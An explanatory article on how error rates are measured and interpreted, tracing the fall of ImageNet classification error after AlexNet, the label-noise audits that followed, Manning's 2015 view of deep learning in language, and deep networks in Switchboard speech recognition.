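# Error rates in computer vision after deep learning, and whether language tasks followed

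## How progress is measured and what Manning observed in 2015

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that works on images, for instance by naming the object in a photograph. Natural language processing works on human language, including translation, answering questions about a text and analysing grammar. Both fields now rely on neural networks, but they adopted them at different speeds and with different results. In 2012 alone, neural networks cut the error rate in image classification by more than a third. Error rates in speech recognition fell by a similar amount at about the same time. Results on most other language tasks improved only modestly until the second half of the 2010s.

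This history interests forecasters because they often use a trend in one modality (a kind of data, such as images, sound, text or video) to predict progress in another. In the years after 2012 they used progress in vision to predict progress in language, and now they use progress in language models to predict progress in vision and robotics. Most of the records needed to judge these predictions are error rates on standard tests, which take some care to interpret.

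### Neural networks and test sets

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In a network for photographs, the first layer takes in pixel values and the last outputs a score for every possible label, such as "dog" or "ship". The weights are random at first, so the scores are meaningless. During training, a program runs a labelled example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with other examples, often millions of times.

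Deep learning means training networks of many layers on large datasets with a great deal of computing power. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such networks learn from the data automatically. Engineers had designed much of the older vision systems by hand, including the visual features the systems looked for. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) attribute the success of depth to composition, in which each layer combines the features of the layer below into more abstract ones, roughly as edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects.

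A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems built years apart. Benchmarks are older than deep learning. In *History of Natural Language Processing*, his lecture slides for a Stanford course, Christopher Manning (2026) credits Cyril Cleverdon with bringing them to language in the Cranfield tests of 1957 to 1967, which paired a small document collection with queries and a complete list of the correct answers.

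### Error rates and the choice of scale

The error rate is the share of test items that a system gets wrong. To compare two systems, researchers often use the relative error reduction:

relative error reduction = (old error − new error) / old error

The size of an improvement depends on how it is measured. For example, if one system lowers the error on a hard test from 30% to 20% and another lowers the error on an easier test from 6% to 4%, the first improves by 10 percentage points and the second by only 2, but both cut the error by a third.

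| Measure of improvement | 30% to 20% | 6% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 2 |
| Relative error reduction | 33% | 33% |
| Fall in the natural logarithm of the error | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Rise in the reciprocal of the error | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Reduction in removable error, if 3% of the answer key is wrong | 37% | 67% |

The error rate fell five times as many percentage points on the hard test as on the easier one, but it fell by the same proportion on both. The reciprocal of the error rate rose five times as much on the easier test.

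If researchers remove a third of the remaining errors every year, an error rate of 30% falls to 20%, then 13%, 9%, 6% and 4%. On an ordinary axis, those figures look like a slowdown. On a logarithmic axis they form a straight line, which forecasters can extend into the future much more easily. The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of items per error, a natural unit for anyone who cares how long a machine runs between failures. A fall from 6% to 4% takes a system from one mistake in about 17 items to one in 25.

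The choice of scale affects how large an advance appears. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared the 2012 jump in image classification with the pace of the previous two years. The jump equalled three years of progress at that pace on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts preferred the transformed scales because reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%, although both remove one percentage point. However, two earlier years of data are too few to determine which scale would have given a straight line.

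Relative reduction is the natural measure for the cases that follow because Manning used it to state his claim. It is less reliable when error rates are near zero. On a test of 1,000 items, a drop from four errors to three is a 25% reduction but could easily be due to chance.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The last row of the table covers label noise, meaning wrong or ambiguous answers in the answer key. If 3% of the key is wrong, and a correct system is marked wrong on each of those items, even a perfect system will have a measured error rate of 3%. A system with a 6% error rate can therefore remove only half of its measured error. If its rate falls to 4%, its total error has dropped by one third, but its removable error has dropped by two thirds.

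Label noise on this scale is common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the checked labels were errors. Errors averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, with 5.8% for the ImageNet photographs, 2.9% for a set of film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. The workers agreed on a different answer for about half of the faulty ImageNet labels. For the rest, they found several right answers, found none, or could not agree.

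When some error can't be removed, a curve that flattens near that floor is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit. Suppose researchers start at 30% error with a 3% floor, and each year remove a third of the error above the floor. The measured error falls from 30% to 21%, 15%, 11%, and then 8.3%, so the relative yearly reduction shrinks from 30% to 24% although the underlying pace never changes.

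Mislabelled test items do not set a strict floor on the error rate, because labelling mistakes are partly systematic and a powerful network can learn them. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled items, larger networks did better than smaller ones against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. An error rate below the apparent floor may therefore reflect skill at reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

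### Human baselines and reused tests

A human baseline is the score that people reached on the same test under stated conditions. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language tests, lists several ways to measure it: averaging the scores of several judges, taking their majority vote, measuring how often annotators agree, or testing the researchers who built the dataset. A majority vote will usually beat the average judge because individual mistakes cancel out, so a system can pass one "human level" and fall short of another on the same items. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the ImageNet baseline rests on the annotations of a single graduate student. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, asks designers to state how they measured human performance and whether the people were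 average or expert.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the top and can no longer be told apart by their scores. This is also different from reaching the human baseline. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. They left human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because good human scores are often missing and partly because systems that have passed the human score may still differ measurably.

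Researchers publish test sets that should, in principle, be kept locked away. For years, many groups then measure themselves against the same items and keep whatever changes raise the score, so some of the progress could be specific to those items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the possible gap between scores on an old test and a new one into three parts: adaptation to the old items, a difference in difficulty between the two collections, and chance in which items were sampled. Chance is the easiest to bound, at about one point in either direction for 10,000 items.

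To tell whether adaptation or harder pictures better explained the drop, Recht and colleagues compared many models at once. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy on fresh data. Accuracy on newly collected ImageNet pictures fell by 11 to 14 points, but the newer and better models lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues more generally that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while absolute scores do not.

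Gains can hold on a fresh test even when scores fall, but this depends on whether they are measured in points or as a relative reduction in error. If the error goes from 30% to 20% on the old test and from 40% to 30% on a fresh one, the gain is 10 points on both, but the relative reduction shrinks from 33% to 25%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes clear that a fresh test of this kind concerns more data from the same source and shows nothing about data from elsewhere. Tests of language models can also suffer from data contamination. The models train on text gathered from the web, which may include the test questions and their answers, and an outsider usually cannot check whether it does.

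### What Manning observed

By 2015 neural networks had become the dominant method in vision and speech, and many papers at the main language conferences were using them. Several prominent researchers expected language to be the next major success, and one panellist compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights. In his presidential address to the Association for Computational Linguistics, Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford, responded by advising the field not to panic. He published part of the address that December as *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015).

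Manning cited Google's voicemail transcription as an example of deep learning's dramatic gains. A new neural network had cut transcription errors by 49%, and he remarked that every researcher dreams of halving the error rate of the best existing system. Deep learning had also improved "higher-level language processing", he wrote, but the gains there were "more modest than sudden 25% or 50% error reductions". He thought this could easily remain true, and suggested that the dramatic gains might only have been possible on "true signal processing tasks".

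Manning gave that suggestion one sentence and did not propose a mechanism, so what follows is an interpretation. Signal processing starts from physical measurements. A photograph is a grid of brightness values and a recording is a long series of air pressures, and no single number in either means anything on its own. Much of the difficulty lies in turning these measurements into categories, and layers of learned features help most with that step. In text, the writer has already done that step by choosing the words. On this reading, transcribing a voicemail is a signal processing task, like recognising a photograph, but parsing a sentence or answering a question about it is not.

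Manning was responding to two doubts that the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan had raised the year before. Jordan found the results in language less convincing than those in vision, and he doubted that huge amounts of data and black-box learning were the right approach to language. Manning agreed about the results but was much less convinced by the second doubt, and his account of the gains helps explain why. He attributed them mostly to word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, so that what a system learns about "Tuesday" carries over to "Thursday". Few language systems yet used a deep hierarchy of learned representations, but he expected deep models to prove useful too and saw the first signs of this in machine translation.

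This casts some doubt on the signal-processing suggestion. If researchers had barely tried truly deep networks on most language tasks, then modest gains from word vectors could not show the limits of deep learning.

Manning later moved the turning point, writing in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022) that "everything changed in 2018", when networks began to learn from enormous quantities of unlabelled text. The neural systems of the preceding five years had worked better than earlier tools, but the approach was still to train a separate model on labelled examples of each task. The 2015 article thus describes the field shortly before its method changed. Manning could not have known then whether language was a different kind of problem from vision or the same kind of problem with later progress.

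### Four questions for each benchmark

The benchmark records can help to settle this if every case answers the same questions.

1. Was there a sudden reduction of 25% or more? The figure is the lower of Manning's two. "Sudden" means within about a year, against the best earlier system on the same test.
2. Did the fall continue? A new method can pay off once and then stall, or it can open a long run of improvement. Close to the level of label noise, a slower fall is hard to interpret.
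3. How long did it take to reach the human baseline? The count starts with the first neural system to take the lead, and the answer depends on who the humans were and how the researchers scored them.
4. Did the gains hold on fresh test data? What matters is whether the newer systems keep their advantage over the older ones on items that none of them has met, even if every score drops.

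## The fall in ImageNet classification error since 2010

Error rates in image classification are unusually easy to compare across years because, from 2010 to 2017, research groups entered their systems in the same yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The organisers scored every entry the same way, and after the first year they kept the test labels secret. Over that period, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25%.

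### The contest

The pictures came from ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted by noun. Its builders took the nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, searched the web in several languages for pictures of each one, and paid crowd workers to confirm what the pictures showed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. By August 2014 the database held 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

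The contest used 1,000 of these categories. They ranged from "red fox" and "stingray" to "hook", "velvet" and "restaurant", and from 2012 they included 120 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and could check them on a validation set of another 50,000. They then submitted predictions for a test set of 100,000 pictures (150,000 in the first year).

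Each picture has one official label, although many pictures show several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system cannot tell which of the two is the official label. The organisers therefore let each system make five guesses per picture and counted the picture as correct if any guess matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which no guess matches, and random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, is always at least as high. In the early contests both measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

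### Hand-designed features in 2010 and 2011

The first two winners worked in two stages, and only the second stage learned from the labels. In the first stage, a program described each picture using features that researchers had designed by hand. The best-known of these, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within small patches of the picture. The program then combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers. In the second stage, a linear classifier multiplied each number by a learned weight and added up the products, once for every category. The categories with the highest sums became the guesses.

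A team from NEC won the 2010 ImageNet challenge with an error of 28.2%. The 2011 winner, XRCE, reached 25.8% by using a richer way of combining image patches, called the Fisher vector. It records how a picture's patches differ from a typical mixture. Both teams had put most of their inventive effort into the first stage, which produced the features. If the features left out a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, the classifier could not recover it, however many labelled pictures it had.

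### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest under the team name SuperVision. Their network later became known as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), describes a single network that takes in pixel values and outputs category scores, so training adjusts all its weights together, including those that pick out visual features.

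AlexNet's first layers are convolutional, which means they use small filters. Each filter in the first layer is a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The program slides the filter across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. The result is high wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The layer has 96 filters, with about 35,000 weights in total. In an ordinary layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. With AlexNet's input of about 150,000 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and about 250,000 units in the first layer, that would require nearly 40 billion weights. Because each filter is the same at every position, a network that has learned to detect a pattern in one part of the picture can detect it anywhere else.

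A pooling step comes after three of the convolutional layers and keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the data and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the object's position.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights in total. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so later filters respond to combinations of edges.

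A network like AlexNet was slow to train with the methods of the time. Many earlier networks passed each unit's sum through a function called tanh, which flattens out for large positive and negative values. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of this function, so a unit on the flat part hardly learns. AlexNet used rectified units, which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the slope is the same for every positive sum. In a small test network, Krizhevsky and colleagues reached a training error of 25% six times faster with rectified units than with tanh. They also wrote a program to run the convolutions on graphics processors, chips made to do many multiplications at once. Even so, training AlexNet took about a week on two of these processors.

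With 60 million weights and 1.2 million pictures, the network could easily memorise its training set. To prevent this, the program trained on random 224-pixel patches of slightly larger images and on their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. It also used dropout, which switched off each unit in two of the ordinary layers with a probability of one half for each training picture. No unit could then depend on any particular other unit, so each had to learn something useful by itself. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

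Few of these ideas were new in 2012. Convolutional networks dated from the twentieth century, and other researchers had already used rectified units. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to the amount of training data, an efficient program and graphics processors, which together let networks learn directly from images without the hand-tuned stages.

### The winning errors from 2010 to 2017

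The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2015 and 2016 from an unofficial data file that the programmer germank (2018) posted online. Results in brackets are from teams that also trained on pictures from outside the contest.

| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error | Relative reduction in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
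| 2010 | Hand-designed features (NEC) | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features (XRCE) | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3%) | 36% (41%) |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks (Clarifai) | 11.7% (11.2%) | 29% (27%) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | Convolutional networks | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | Convolutional networks | 2.25% | 25% |

The largest drop in percentage points came in 2012, when AlexNet cut the error by about 9 points, compared with 5 in 2014 and 3 in 2015. The 2014 and 2015 reductions were proportionally larger, however. From 2011 to 2017 the error fell by an average of a third per year, so AlexNet began a long run of improvement.

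The error rate fell partly because almost everyone changed methods at once. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the first three contests combined, and most of them used convolutional networks. The 2014 contest attracted 36 teams. The 2013 winner, Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks similar to AlexNet, and the next two winners changed the network design.

GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, applied filters of several sizes side by side, so that one layer could respond to both small and large patterns. This would normally take a lot of computation, but GoogLeNet first compressed the data with lightweight intermediate layers, so the network could be deeper and wider without much more computation. The runner-up, VGG, had an error of 7.3%. It kept a plainer design and tested the effect of depth, using up to 19 layers of weights.

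ResNet had up to 152 layers. Simply stacking that many had not worked, because very deep plain networks were harder to train and could end up with higher errors than shallower ones. ResNet added a shortcut around every few layers, so that a group of layers with input x outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is what the layers compute. The layers then need to learn only a correction to their input, and if no correction is needed, F(x) can be near zero. The shortcut also gives the training signal a direct path back to the early layers.

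In 2014 the winner's lead was still far larger than chance could explain, but by 2015 the best teams were nearly tied. In germank's file, the top two teams of 2015 are 0.014 percentage points apart, or 14 pictures in 100,000. The ten best of 2016 all have errors between 2.99% and 3.42%.

### How large the jump of 2012 was

AlexNet cut error by 36%, clearly more than the 25% that was Manning's lower figure for a dramatic gain. But the 2011 and 2012 contests used slightly different tests, because the organisers had replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. Two other comparisons avoid this problem. AlexNet can be compared with the 2012 runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test pictures, where the best published error with hand-designed features was 25.7%.

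| Comparison | Old error | AlexNet's error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of 2011, top-5 | 25.8% | 16.4% | 36% |
| Runner-up of 2012, top-5 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |
| Best earlier result on the 2010 test, top-5 | 25.7% | 17.0% | 34% |
| Best earlier result on the 2010 test, top-1 | 45.7% | 37.5% | 18% |

All three top-5 comparisons meet Manning's threshold. The abstract on the conference's website gives a top-5 error of 18.9% for the 2010 test, which would still be a 26% reduction. On the stricter top-1 measure, however, the same network made only 18% fewer errors on the same pictures, which is below the threshold. Since most language tests allow one answer per item, using top-5 error for images makes the vision result look somewhat more dramatic than it would under the language rules.

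AI Impacts estimated how many years of ordinary progress the 2012 jump represented. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012, which is almost four years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that actually passed leaves a jump of about three years. The same calculation gives four years using the logarithm of the error and almost six using its reciprocal. All three estimates are below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

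The earlier trend is uncertain because it rests on only two contests. A change of one percentage point in the 2011 winner's error rate would shrink the jump on the raw scale to a year and a half if the error were lower, or increase it to more than six years if the error were higher. The organisers also replaced 321 categories between the two contests, which could quite possibly have shifted the error rate by that much. The estimate does show that AlexNet was ahead of the trend, but the number of years is little more than a guess.

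The same contest included harder tasks, on which progress was less sudden and the gains varied in size and timing. In single-object localisation, a system has to name an object and draw a box around it. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 33.5% in 2012, a reduction of 21%, and then to 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. AlexNet's team won this task too in 2012, with a third fewer errors than the runner-up. Over the whole period to 2014, localisation error fell by a factor of 1.7, compared with 4.2 for classification. In object detection, where a system must find every object of 200 kinds, the main accuracy score nearly doubled from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that extra training data accounted for only a few points of this gain.

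### The human baseline

The often-quoted human error of 5.1% comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The first annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing five categories for each. The annotator labelled about one picture a minute, but some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes. The annotator missed 76 pictures, or 5.1%. GoogLeNet missed 6.8% of the same pictures.

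A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of these errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. GoogLeNet got 5.8% of the same 258 pictures wrong. The two annotators' error rates differed more from each other than either did from GoogLeNet's.

People without practice do worse still. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without a time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. They were staff and friends of the organisation, not a random sample, so the result is only a rough guide to untrained performance. AlexNet, the first neural network to win the contest, passed that median in 2012. Three years later, ResNet passed the trained annotator, with an error rate of 4.5% for a single network on the validation set and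 3.57% for the contest entry, which combined several networks.

The person and the machine had similar average scores, but these are an imperfect measure of visual ability because the human score also depended on knowledge and memory. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% involved fine distinctions such as breeds of dog, and another 24% arose because the annotator did not know or had forgotten that a category existed. Someone who knew the breeds and remembered the categories better would have set a lower baseline. GoogLeNet made few errors of these kinds. It typically failed on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys. None of the annotator's errors came from a small or thin object.

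The baseline is also statistically uncertain. With 76 errors in 1,500 pictures, the annotator's true error rate could plausibly be between 4% and 6%. Both annotators were wrong on 2.4% of the 204 pictures they both labelled. Two people pooling their answers might have come close to that error rate, and no contest winner got below it until 2017.

### New pictures and corrected labels

The contest kept its test labels secret to guard against over-tuning, but researchers could always tune their networks on the public validation set. Later networks still had lower error rates than earlier ones on the new pictures that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019, although the relative reduction in error was smaller than on the validation set.

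Wrong labels were a bigger problem than reuse of the pictures. In 2014 the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3%, but later audits found far more.

| Audit | Pictures | Original labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 from the test set | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | All 50,000 in the validation set, but people reviewed only labels that an algorithm had flagged | 5.8% |
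| Beyer and colleagues | All 50,000 in the validation set | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 in the validation set | About 12% |

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet pictures. Several networks proposed categories for each picture and human raters accepted or rejected them, so a picture could have more than one correct label. Gains in accuracy on the original labels still went with gains on the new ones, but the link had weakened over the years. The best networks had also begun to match the new labels more often than the original labels did. The figure of 15.7% comes from a later count by Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using these labels.

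*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of the labels. Seven trained annotators checked all 50,000 validation images. They studied each group of related categories before they started, rewrote definitions that did not fit the images, and drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

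A likely reason the estimates differ so widely, from 0.3% to 12%, is that each group looked for errors differently. A person who sees a desert snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" will probably accept the label. Volkov and colleagues traced one such picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. However, Guo found that the two complete relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the pictures. Annotators in both also saw suggestions from computer models, which could have biased some answers towards the models' typical outputs.

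Because the labels are this unreliable, many of the errors that top networks still make are not real mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed such errors in 2022 and, according to Guo's summary, found that this was true of roughly half. Guo then found that all 66 supervised networks in the main comparison, meaning networks trained on the ImageNet labels, misclassified 1,892 of the 50,000 validation pictures. Where the new annotators reached a clear verdict on these pictures, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 204 of the 1,892 pictures had a single, correctly labelled object.

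Wrong labels also affect attempts to make harder tests. A common way to replace a saturated benchmark is to keep only the pictures that existing systems get wrong, but this selects mislabeled pictures along with hard ones. About half the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. Checking the selected pictures by hand can prevent this problem. People did so for ImageNet-A, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

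### The best current score

Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly reported top-1 accuracy on the public validation set. On OpenCodePapers' community leaderboard, *image classification on imagenet*, the best score rose from 88.4% in November 2019 to 90.2% in March 2020 and 91.0% in May 2022. The last score came from CoCa, a model trained on pictures paired with text. In February 2023, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reported a further gain of 0.1 points. Codesota's ranking, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), still listed CoCa first when it was updated in May 2026. Top-1 error thus fell by 22% in the two and a half years to May 2022 and has barely changed since.

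Top-5 accuracy has even less room to improve. One model on the OpenCodePapers list reached 99.02% in November 2021, an error of 0.98%. The contest's last winner had an error of 2.25%, measured on a different set of images.

Wrong labels probably explain the pause in the error rate's fall. The best top-1 error is about 9%, but about 12% of the labels are wrong. A system that correctly named what is in every picture would therefore score about 88%, below the current record of about 91%. To reach 91%, a model has to match some of the wrong labels.

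The results of Volkov and colleagues allow an estimate of how often this happens. They tested EVA-02, one of the strongest supervised networks, on the 48,114 pictures that show at least one valid category. It matched the original label on about 43,900 of them, but gave only about 42,600 acceptable answers on the pictures whose original label was right. The other 1,300 or more matches must have come from the 4,150 pictures whose original label was wrong, so EVA-02 repeated the official mistake on roughly a third of those. Some of these errors will be confusions between things that look alike, but the network probably learned others from training pictures that crowd workers had mislabelled in the same way.

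General-purpose models have had less opportunity to learn such habits. Volkov and colleagues also tested several multimodal language models, which take in both pictures and text. On pictures with one object and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 named the object correctly 46% of the time, compared with 36% for EVA-02. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's stayed at 91.4%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported the same pattern in 625 of the categories, where one multimodal model gained 10.8 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1. Part of these gains comes from more lenient scoring, since the new labels accept any of several objects in a picture. The supervised networks are still well ahead, but by less than the original labels indicated.

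For systems near the top, a further half point on ImageNet is very weak evidence that they see better. For weaker systems the score is still informative, because a ten-point difference is too large for label noise to explain. A high score also does not mean that the underlying task is solved. Volkov and colleagues cropped the validation pictures so that each contained exactly one labelled object, often not the most prominent one in the original photograph. On these crops, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

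## Speech recognition improved suddenly, parsing slowly

Researchers began applying deep learning to two language tasks, speech recognition and sentence analysis, around 2010. In speech recognition, replacing one component of an existing recogniser with a deep network cut errors on telephone calls by about a third. In sentence analysis, which includes working out the grammar of a sentence, early neural networks did little more than match the older programs.

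### Word error rate and the Switchboard test

A program scores a speech recogniser by lining up the recogniser's output with a human transcript and counting the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the transcript

Suppose a caller says "I was going to call her on Friday" and the recogniser outputs "I was go to call on Friday night". It has replaced "going" with "go", dropped "her" and added "night". Three mistakes against eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5%. Because added words count as mistakes, the rate can exceed 100%. All mistakes count equally, so missing "the" raises the rate as much as missing a surname.

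The best-known test comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran an evaluation using 2.1 hours of these calls, with 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. A companion set, CallHome, contains calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually and are harder to transcribe.

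### A deep network inside an old recogniser

In a speech recogniser of 2010, one program cut the recording into overlapping slices, usually 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and reduced each to a few dozen numbers. An acoustic model then estimated how well each slice fitted each of several thousand states. A state is a piece of a speech sound in a particular context, such as the start of the vowel in "cat". A hidden Markov model described how one state follows another, and a language model estimated how probable each sequence of words was. Finally, a search program looked for the sequence of words with the best combined score from the three models.

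The usual acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the sounds belonging to each state with overlapping bell-shaped distributions. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that such models gain little from neighbouring slices because they work best when their inputs are uncorrelated. A deep network doesn't need uncorrelated inputs, so it could take in eleven slices at once and output the probability that the middle one belonged to each state.

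The swap needed one conversion. The hidden Markov model requires the probability of the sound given the state, but the network outputs the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

p(sound) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which words the program chooses. The program only has to divide each network output by the state's frequency in the training data. If the network gives silence 40% and a rare consonant 10%, but silence fills 20% of the training data and the consonant 0.1%, the scores become 2 and 100. The rest of the recogniser could stay the same. The old acoustic model labelled the network's training data by working out which state each slice of a transcribed recording belonged to.

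### The first results on telephone speech

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tried deep neural networks on telephone calls. The word error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1% on the Switchboard test and from 27.4% to 18.5% on calls from Fisher, a later, similar collection. Both are relative reductions of about 32%. The old and new systems used the same 309 hours of training speech and the same language model, so the acoustic model accounts for the difference.

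Hinton and colleagues break the gain into steps:

| Acoustic model | Switchboard | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours of speech | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, after further refinements | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, several passes | 17.1% | 18.6% |

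With a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and no neighbouring slices, the network performed worse than the model it replaced. Increasing the depth from one hidden layer to seven, with about the same number of weights, removed 24% of the errors on both tests.

The last row of the table makes the advance look less sudden. The best older system listed had nearly seven times as much training speech and combined the results of several passes. The deep network's error rate was only 6% lower than that system's on Switchboard and less than 1% lower on Fisher. Switching to a deep network helped about as much as a sevenfold increase in data plus a good deal of extra engineering, but it lowered the record by far less than 25%.

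The gain also varied by task. Hinton and colleagues report error reductions of 23% for Google's voice input, 9% for YouTube videos and 7% for broadcast news. On Bing voice searches, where they counted wrong sentences instead of wrong words, the reduction was 16%. All of these are signal processing tasks, but only the telephone results exceed the lower of Manning's two figures.

### From 16% to 4% in ten years

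Switchboard had seen long stretches of slow progress before. According to Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, a strong recogniser had an error rate of 43% in 1995, and the best reached 19.3% in 2000. IBM's winning system of 2004 scored 15.2%, though in a different evaluation. After 2011 the record fell quickly:

| Year | System | Word error rate on Switchboard | Relative reduction since the row above |
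|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | First deep acoustic model (Microsoft) | 16.1% | – |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 35% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 23% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 28% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | 12% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 16% |

From 2011 to 2017 the error fell by an average of 17% a year, about half the pace of the ImageNet contest.

Much of the later progress involved recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each step to the next:

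new state = f(W × current input + U × previous state)

W and U are grids of learned weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle a sequence of any length. Information from an early item can affect the output much later, but in practice plain recurrent networks lose it quickly. Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, add learned gates that control how much of the state to keep, overwrite and pass on.

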